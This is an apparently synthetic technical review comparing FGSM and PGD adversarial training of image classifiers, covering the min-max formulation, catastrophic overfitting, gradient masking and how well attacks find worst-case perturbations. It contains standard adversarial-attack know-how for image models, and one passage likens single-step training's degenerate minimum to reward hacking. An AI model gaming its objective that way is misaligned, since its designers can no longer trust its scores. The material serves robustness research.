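# FGSM and PGD adversarial training: why they learn different features and transfer differently

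## The two training methods and the two kinds of transfer

Adversarial training is a method of making a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, resistant to small deliberate changes in its input. Throughout training, a program alters the training images to make the current network misclassify them, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Most work alters the images by one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) changes it in several smaller ones. Researchers have reported that the two kinds of training produce networks with different features, the patterns in an image to which a network's inner layers respond. They have also reported that the networks behave differently when reused for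 a new task or attacked with images prepared on another network.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet stopped recognising the animal. No pixel changed by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

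Their explanation starts with a classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at ε, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

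The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an image may be changed. Work on FGSM and PGD mostly measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel value may move by up to ε in either direction. The usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the 0 to 255 pixel range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses that value for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The field chose these limits so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere inside the budget.

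A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The permitted changes therefore form a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the original image, and an attack searches that box.

### A search inside a search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work has adopted:

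min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. E is the average over the data.

The inner problem in the formula is to find, with the weights fixed, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, which amounts to attacking the network. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the program runs an attack, then updates the weights as in ordinary training, using the perturbed images in place of the originals.

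Finding the worst perturbation exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that a closely related task, computing how many inputs a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Adversarial training therefore searches for the worst perturbation approximately. FGSM and PGD are two ways to do this, and the outer training procedure can be the same for both.

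### One step and several steps

FGSM computes the perturbed image x′ as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. If the loss were linear in the image throughout the box, no perturbation in the box could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss of a deep network curves, however, so the gradient at the centre of the box may poorly predict the loss at its corners.

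PGD takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In this rule, xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The clip operation moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. PGD-k means PGD with k steps.

Suppose a pixel has value 100 and the budget is 8, so it can lie anywhere from 92 to 108. FGSM moves it straight to 92 or 108. PGD with steps of 2 might start it at 103 and move it to 105, then 107. The next step would reach 109, so clipping puts it at 108. By then the other pixels have also moved, and the gradient for this pixel may have changed sign, in which case the next steps move it back to 106 and then 104. FGSM cannot make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

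For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255 (ε/4), settings that became common. Four steps in one direction move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, which leaves three steps to change direction. Their attack starts at a random point in the box around the image. This random start distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative method, an older iterated version of FGSM that starts at the image itself.

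FGSM can have a random start too. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) shift every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, take one step of 1.25ε and clip the result. The literature uses "FGSM training" for training both with and without the random start, but results for one may not hold for the other.

Extra attack steps require more computation. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient, and the weight update needs one more pair. For each batch, ordinary training therefore computes one gradient, FGSM training two and PGD-7 training eight. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) generalize this to k steps, which take roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On the same graphics card, Wong and colleagues needed about 25 seconds for one epoch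 (a full pass through the training images) with FGSM and about 105 seconds with PGD-7, close to the expected ratio of four. A random start adds almost no computation because it requires no gradient. This fourfold speedup is the main reason researchers have kept working on single-step training despite its record of failures.

### Attacks and the measurement of robustness

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Adversarial training uses FGSM and PGD as white-box attacks on the current network. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker can observe. Some rely on the network's output scores, and others only on its final label. An attacker who can observe nothing computes adversarial examples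 on a different network, called the surrogate, and tries them on the network under attack, called the victim.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, so the number means little unless the attack is named. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for PGD-7 and 45.8% for PGD-20. Under a black-box attack using PGD-7 examples from an independently trained copy, it was 64.2%. Each accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist.

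Even PGD with many steps can fail to find many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to the fixed step size, which may be chosen badly, and to the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published defence they tested, almost every entry of the gradient came out as zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD effective again and revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

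Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss. The second is the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients, so it can find adversarial examples for networks whose gradients mislead the other three. AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, which makes results from different laboratories comparable.

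Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation, with a separate column for cases where another attack lowers accuracy further. RobustBench remains the most widely used standard of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds ordinary, non-robust networks for comparison.

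### Two meanings of "transfer"

Task transfer means reusing a network trained on one task (the source) for another (the target). An engineer can keep the trained layers unchanged and fit only a new final layer, which is called fixed-feature transfer, or continue training some or all of the layers on data from the new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) tests fixed-feature transfer from ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets. Such studies measure the reused network's accuracy on the new task, which is separate from its resistance to attack. A network may keep either property after transfer and lose the other.

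Attack transfer is how well adversarial examples computed on one network fool another, the victim. Neither network is retrained, and only the perturbed images pass between them. Wang and colleagues measure transfer by the share of these images that the victim misclassifies, so a high number means strong transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports the victim's accuracy instead, so a low number means strong transfer.

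Awad and colleagues also call the surrogate the "source" and call the victim the "target", but in task transfer those words mean the old task and the new one. Using "source" and "target" only for tasks, and "surrogate" and "victim" for attacks, is less confusing. Feature transfer to new tasks helps anyone who reuses a network, whereas the transfer of adversarial examples is a danger to whoever runs the victim.

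### Failures of single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training, while the network still appears to resist the training attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a typical run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM.

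In gradient masking, the gradient no longer points to harmful perturbations, so weak attacks fail while strong ones succeed. Some defences are designed to mask gradients, for instance by adding random elements to the network, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training can do so unintentionally. According to Pan, catastrophic overfitting ends in gradient masking.

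Label leaking occurs when a network is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attributed it to using the true label to compute the perturbation. They argued that a one-step change is so regular that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. The effect disappeared when they built the examples without the true label. Mądry and colleagues used the term more loosely, for networks that overfitted to FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD, which is close to what Wong and colleagues later named catastrophic overfitting. Any of these failures can produce high accuracy against FGSM, so that accuracy alone is poor evidence of robustness.

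### The claims in dispute

In a workshop paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) compared FGSM and PGD training under task transfer. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, in separate runs with clean images only, with FGSM examples and with PGD examples, and then reused it on CIFAR-10. PGD used the common settings of 7 steps of ε/4. Half of each adversarial training batch was clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images. Davchev, Korres and colleagues tested the reused networks with white-box attacks and with black-box attacks computed on a separate network, so the study involves both kinds of transfer.

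They concluded that PGD training yields more general features, which transfer more easily to a new task. They also suggested a reason why iterative training makes the stronger defence, namely that iterative attacks avoid getting stuck in poor local minima. The minima in question belong to the attack's search through the box and not to the search for weights. An attack gets stuck when it reaches a perturbation that no small change improves, although a far more harmful one exists elsewhere within the budget. (In the min-max formula, where the attack raises the loss, such a point is a local maximum. The wording differs only by a change of sign.)

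According to both claims, PGD's advantage comes from its repeated steps. But replacing FGSM with PGD-7 also shrinks the step from ε to ε/4, usually adds a random start, and lets pixels end up anywhere inside the budget instead of only at its edge. The FGSM run may also have suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which case the comparison is between a working defence and a failed one. If that failure explains the reported differences, FGSM networks that avoid it should learn much the same features as PGD networks and transfer about as well. If the number of steps itself matters, a gap should remain even between runs without catastrophic overfitting. The following sections test both claims on this point, starting with the mathematics of the inner problem.

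## Mathematical arguments about one step, many steps and poor optima

Extra attack steps help only if the loss gradient changes inside the perturbation budget. If the gradient is constant there, one step already finds the worst perturbation, and FGSM training and PGD training fit the network to nearly the same images. The mathematical arguments therefore depend on the shape of the loss around each image and how that shape changes with the weights.

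### Where one step is exact

Write g for the loss gradient at the image x, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value i. If the gradient is the same throughout the box of permitted changes, a perturbation δ changes the loss by exactly

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel value has its own term and its own limit, so an attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every pixel value gives the FGSM perturbation, δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the approximated loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM this way, by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at the image.

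The sign function comes from the ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes, the best perturbation points in the direction of the gradient and changes some pixels much more than others. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a formula that covers the family of such norms and reduces to the sign rule for ℓ∞.

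Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, give local linearity, meaning a constant gradient inside the box, as the condition for FGSM to be optimal. A slightly weaker condition is enough. If every gradient entry keeps its sign throughout the box, the loss still rises steadily towards the same corner. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is curved, but the weights fix the sign of each gradient entry.

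Suppose an image has two pixel values, the loss has gradient (3, −1) everywhere, and each value can change by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM raises the first value by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, so the loss rises by 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. Raising both values by 0.1 would increase the loss by only 0.2. PGD with seven steps of ε/4, starting at the image, moves in the same direction as FGSM and reaches the same point after four steps. Clipping undoes the last three steps because they would exceed the budget.

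With a random start, PGD-7 can do slightly worse than FGSM here. Seven steps of ε/4 move a pixel by at most 1.75ε, so a pixel that starts at the opposite edge of the box, 2ε from its best value, ends 0.25ε short. Averaged over uniformly random starts, the gain is 0.394 instead of 0.4.

Real networks come close to this situation before training begins. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. They study a network with random weights and one convolutional layer, which compares small patterns called filters with patches of the image. They prove that as the numbers of filters and patches grow without limit, the alignment is at least 0.5 for any budget,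 and that this bound approaches 1 when the budget is small compared with the pixel values. FGSM training therefore starts with a nearly exact attack. However, the proof applies only to random weights, so it does not guarantee that the gradients stay aligned during training.

### Where the loss curves

Now let a single pixel value change by δ, with −8 ≤ δ ≤ 8, and let the loss be

L(δ) = 2 − (δ − 3)²/64

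The clean image, at δ = 0, has a loss of 1.86. The slope there is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to δ = 8, past the peak at δ = 3. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.61 at δ = 8, but the actual loss is 1.61, so FGSM has made the image easier than the clean one. A network with many such curves would show label leaking.

PGD with a step size of 2 moves from 0 to 2 and then to 4, where the slope is negative, so it alternates between 2 and 4. Both points have a loss of 1.98, while the maximum loss is 2.

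The linear approximation fails here because it omits a term, half the second derivative times δ². This error grows with the square of the distance, so halving the step divides it by four. A single step of 4 would also have reached 1.98, as good as PGD's result, so the gain in this example comes from the shorter step rather than the repetition. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the benefit of FGSM's random start in the same way. After clipping, the random start and the step of 1.25ε give a perturbation about 11% shorter on average than plain FGSM's, and the linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance.

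Repetition matters when pixels interact. Let two pixel values each vary between −1 and 1, with a loss gain of

δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − δ₁δ₂

At the image both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1) and gains 0.5. Shortening the step raises this to at most 0.56. PGD with steps of 0.25 also begins by raising both values. But once the first value has passed 0.5, the slope for the second turns negative and PGD starts to lower it. After seven steps PGD is at (1, −0.5) with a gain of 1.25, and two more steps would reach the best corner, (1, −1), for a gain of 1.5. No single step in the direction of the initial signs can reach that corner, because the right direction for the second value depends on the first.

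PGD has a weakness of its own, which appears when the loss has several peaks. Return to the single pixel and let its loss be the larger of the old curve and a second one:

L(δ) = max( 2 − (δ − 3)²/64, 3 − (δ + 6)²/20 )

The curves cross at δ = −1. To the right of that point the only peak is the old one, of height 2, while to the left the loss climbs to 3 at δ = −6. PGD from the image climbs to the right as before and stalls at 1.98. Further steps would not help, since the gradient always leads back to the lower peak. A random start falls to the left of −1 with probability 7/16, and PGD then climbs to the higher peak. Five independent random starts all miss it about 6% of the time. A random start can also help a single step. One step of 10 from δ = −3, clipped to the budget, ends at −8 with a loss of 2.8.

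Mądry and colleagues train with one random start per image and rely on the image getting a new one in the next epoch. The effect of using only one start depends on how much the peaks in the loss differ in height in real networks. In their tests with many restarts, the peaks had similar heights.

### From a good attack to a good weight update

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. The outer problem, though, is to lower the worst-case loss,

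φ(θ) = max over δ in the box of L(θ, x + δ, y)

and a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify ignoring this effect with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. The theorem assumes that the set of permitted perturbations is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. Then, if the weights move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

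φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in D*(θ) of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here D*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If the set has only one member, δ*, the gradient of φ is ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), which is the quantity that training computes.

For example, let L = θδ − δ²/2, where the single weight θ lies within the budget. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating L with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ. The two results agree because L is flat in δ at its maximum, so the shift in the worst perturbation as θ changes has no first-order effect on the loss.

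The theorem gives no such guarantee for an update computed at a poor perturbation. In the single-curve example, FGSM training would lower the loss at δ = 8, but the theorem does not imply that the loss at δ = 3 would also fall. This is the strongest mathematical reason to prefer PGD, but it concerns the quality of the perturbation, so the same guarantee applies to FGSM where the loss is locally linear.

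Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions. Most networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and many use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Both create kinks where the gradient does not exist. Mądry and colleagues do not expect the kinks to cause problems, because they make up a vanishingly small part of the space and training is unlikely to land exactly on one.

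The other violation is more serious, because PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem only to a part of the box where the point PGD found has the highest loss. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker who must stay in that part. This argument is correct but weak, because any point has the highest loss in a region that contains only that point, so the argument applies to bad attacks as well as good ones. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a firmer guarantee, but its convergence proof requires every perturbation to come within a set tolerance of the true maximum.

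Even when an attack finds the worst perturbation exactly, the resulting training step may not lower the worst-case loss φ. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to argue that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The original proof shows that φ rises along the gradient and infers that it falls in the opposite direction, but this inference can fail when two perturbations tie for worst.

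Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, and two weights, a and b, both start at zero. The loss changes by a under A and by −a + 2b under B. Training on A alone lowers a by some amount t. This reduces the loss under A by t but raises the loss under B, and therefore the worst-case loss, by t, however small t is. Lowering both weights by t/2 would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this failure to relying on a single adversarial example.

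As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues compute several adversarial examples per image and combine their gradients into one direction. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (layers that rescale their inputs using the statistics of the current batch), and they report that current theory cannot explain why.

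In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns making their best reply. They prove that this process may never settle, even for a linear classifier. Under an ℓ∞ budget, one sign step solves the inner problem of a linear classifier exactly, so extra attack steps could not fix this failure.

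### The degenerate minimum of the single-step objective

FGSM training does not solve the min-max problem itself. It solves

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y) ]

In this formula, the weights appear in both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore lower the objective by making the network resist strong perturbations or by making the attack produce weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for sufficiently flexible networks, the objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. At a robust minimum, the loss is close to zero everywhere in the box, including at the FGSM point. At a degenerate minimum, it is close to zero at the FGSM point but much higher elsewhere.

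The single-pixel curve shows how training could move towards the degenerate kind. Replace the divisor 64 with 16, which makes the curve sharper and leaves its peak where it was:

| Point | δ | Loss, divisor 64 | Loss, divisor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| FGSM | 8 | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| PGD, steps of 2 | 2 or 4 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| True maximum | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The sharper curve greatly lowers the FGSM loss and also lowers the clean loss, but the worst-case loss is unchanged. The same change would barely lower the PGD training loss, because the PGD attack stays near the peak.

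Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which a network would learn to recognise one kind of perturbed image. They found that even undefended networks could easily classify single-step examples computed on networks trained this way, so the attack itself had become weaker. They compare the effect to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

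The argument assumes a network flexible enough to bring the loss close to zero with either the degenerate or the robust solution. Networks for CIFAR-10 are not that flexible, and on that dataset the degenerate solution can score far better than the robust one. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network with FGSM, it classified 95.1% of FGSM examples, 90.3% of clean images and none of the PGD-7 examples correctly. Their PGD-trained network classified 56.1% of FGSM examples correctly, so it looks much worse than this failed defence by the measure that FGSM training uses.

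Several attack steps make the degenerate solution harder to reach, but the reasoning of Tramèr and colleagues does not require a single-step attack. Any approximate attack that uses the current network's gradients gives the weights some influence over the attack's strength. They mention stronger attacks as one remedy, but these require a lot of computation. Their own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, keeps the single step and adds perturbations computed on other, already trained networks. Training cannot weaken these added perturbations because those networks stay fixed. If this remedy works as intended, the harm comes from the weights' influence on the attack, and extra steps are one way to limit that influence.

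Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) claim in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training also reaches a degenerate minimum. They trained a network with PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, under an ℓ∞ limit and attacked it under an ℓ2 limit. Its accuracy was 92.8% against ordinary ℓ2 PGD but 0.0% against their new attack, which estimates the curvature of the loss from gradients at randomly shifted points.

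This shows that PGD can miss harmful perturbations, but not that training reached a degenerate minimum in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. That would require much worse perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget used for training, where the new attack lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3%. Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10, where they think training is too hard for the model to reach even a degenerate minimum.

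### What "stuck in local minima" can mean

Davchev and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks avoid poor local minima, but they conflate a claim about how the attack searches the box, a claim about where the weights end up, and a conjecture about the weights training starts from.

FGSM's search for an attack cannot get stuck, because it takes one step and stops. It typically errs by overshooting or by moving some pixels in the wrong direction. PGD corrects such errors but can stall at a lower local maximum of the loss. The claim that FGSM gets stuck in poor optima and PGD avoids them is therefore backwards when applied to the attack's search.

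The works that Davchev and colleagues cite support this reading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list signs that a defence is masking its gradients. One is that a single-step attack outperforms an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck in a local minimum. They also tested PGD adversarial training and found no sign of masking. The PGD-trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, in line with its published results. This is good evidence that PGD training gives real robustness, but it does not compare PGD with FGSM training or explain why iterative training works.

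The other work they cite is an earlier paper on attack methods by two of the same three researchers. It warns that gradient descent is a greedy search that can get stuck, and its remedy is to start from several random points near the original image. These random starts apply to the image, not to the model's weights.

An attack can also stall without the usual warning signs. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes defences in which one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and leads the attack in a poor direction. Four such defences passed the standard tests for masked gradients, although their robustness was overestimated. Extra steps do not help if the same term keeps dominating the gradient.

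In the argument of Tramèr and colleagues, the degenerate solution is a global minimum of the single-step objective, so it is wrong to call it a local minimum in the weights. Pan also found no barrier in the training loss between robust and collapsed weights. PGD training avoids the failure by changing the objective so that weights that only weaken a single-step attack no longer have a low loss, not by searching the old objective more thoroughly.

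Davchev and colleagues conjecture that transferring robust features as starting weights may help iterative methods avoid weak attacks by giving the optimisation a better starting point. In PGD, however, the search for each perturbation starts at a point in the box around the image, wherever the weights came from. The starting weights can affect that search only by changing the shape of the loss. If Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result for random weights carries over to deep networks, the loss is already close to linear early in training, so the starting weights can do little to improve it then.

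Davchev and colleagues did find a benefit from robust starting weights. They trained networks with PGD on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with white-box PGD. Accuracy was 36.1% from random weights, 39.2% from weights trained on clean CIFAR-100 images, and 41.3% from weights trained on CIFAR-100 with PGD. Ordinary starting weights therefore gave 3.1 points of the 5.2-point gain, and robust ones added the other 2.1. They report one figure for each network and no measure of variation between runs. They also did not measure how close the training attack came to the worst perturbation, so the gain could equally come from better features for recognising images.

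## Measurements of how well each attack finds the worst perturbation

To check how close an attack comes to the worst perturbation, researchers hold a trained network's weights fixed and search the box around each test image more thoroughly than training did. A solver can compute the exact worst perturbation only for small networks. For large networks, researchers have to compare the attack with a stronger one, which may also fall short.

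### Restarting PGD from many points

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from up to 100,000 random points in the box around each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, whether the network had ordinary or PGD training, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the line between two of these maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some harmful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the image, a direction in which FGSM's linear approximation predicts a lower loss.

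Because the peaks have nearly equal heights, one run does about as well as 100,000, which supports training with a single random start per image. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much better maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. A random start finds a peak only if it lands in the peak's basin, the set of points from which PGD climbs to it. For 100,000 starts to have a 95% chance of hitting a basin, it must fill at least 0.003% of the box of permitted perturbations. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, even a basin that covered 99% of the permitted range of every pixel value would fill only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box, so 100,000 starts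 would almost certainly miss it. All the runs also use PGD, so a misleading gradient can mislead every one of them.

An image near the boundary between two classes can be classified correctly in most attack runs but misclassified in one that reaches a slightly higher loss. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network classified 93.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps.

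### One step against several on ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues measured how well a single-step attack works on a network trained to resist it. They mainly tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet against a variant of FGSM. This variant takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a perturbation budget of up to 16/256.

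For 1,000 test images they compared the loss after this single step with the loss after an iterative attack:

approximation ratio = loss after one step / loss after the iterative attack

On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack's loss averaged 19% of the iterative attack's. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as getting "within 19%" of the optimum. They treat lower figures as worse, so 19% must be the fraction reached, not the shortfall that "within" would normally mean. The true maximum is unknown and may exceed the iterative attack's loss, so the single step reaches at most 19% of it on average.

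The single step made the ordinary network misclassify 69.6% of test images, even though the ratio was only 19%. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so an iterative attack can keep raising it long after the label has changed. For example, the loss is 2.3 if one step cuts the probability of the correct class to 10%, and 12 if an iterative attack cuts it to six in a million. The ratio is then 19%, although the network probably gives a wrong label in both cases.

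On the network trained with single steps, the ratio fell to 7%. The drop was similar on a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, from 17% to 8%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on Inception v3. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction, and a cosine of 0.02 would mean 51%. Chance alone would give 50%.

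The cosine is weaker evidence than the ratio, because two equally strong perturbations can be nearly perpendicular, as the restarts of PGD showed. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss around the images does not explain why the single step failed. The gradient pointed in a less useful direction, as one would expect at the degenerate minimum.

The averages also hide large differences between images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient and changed the label. On the trained network, at budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the others.

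### A random step before the gradient

Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the images, so Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that leaves this region before computing the gradient. It moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, computes the gradient there, and takes a step of ε − α along its sign. Like FGSM, it needs only one gradient.

They set α to ε/2. A pixel value then moves by the full ε if the random step and the gradient step agree, and returns to its original value if they disagree. About half the values therefore end up unchanged, but the attack was still stronger than the plain single step on every network they tested. The table gives the share of 10,000 ImageNet test images that each network misclassified.

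| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, single-step trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, single-step trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On an Inception v3 trained with single-step attacks, a random step followed by one gradient step was a stronger attack than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's gradient at the image is worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. The result did not hold for the trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps were stronger.

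The attack does not expose every masked gradient. Mądry and colleagues tried a version of it on their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, which still classified 95.0% of the perturbed images correctly, although PGD-7 reduced its accuracy to zero. On their PGD-trained network, the random step weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%. Where the loss is close to linear, cancelling part of the perturbation leaves some of the allowed perturbation unused.

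Training on the randomised attack is not a reliable defence. When Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST, the network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

Their ensemble method, which adds perturbations from other networks to the training data, restored much of the lost attack quality. The ratio rose to 13% and 18% in two versions of Inception v3, and two gradient steps again did more damage than the randomised attack. But these networks still failed under white-box iterative attacks about as often as the network trained with single steps alone. The ratio therefore measures how well a single step works on a network, and a high ratio doesn't imply robustness, since ordinary networks also have a high ratio and almost no robustness.

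### What PGD misses

In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of fast training methods under common settings, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, 46.7% under PGD-20 and 46.3% under PGD-50. Going from 20 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but AutoAttack lowered it to 44.3%, so at least 4% of the images that survived PGD-50 had an adversarial example that PGD-50 had missed. When Pan and Yao evaluated a running average of the weights instead, the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack grew from 2.0 to 3.7 points.

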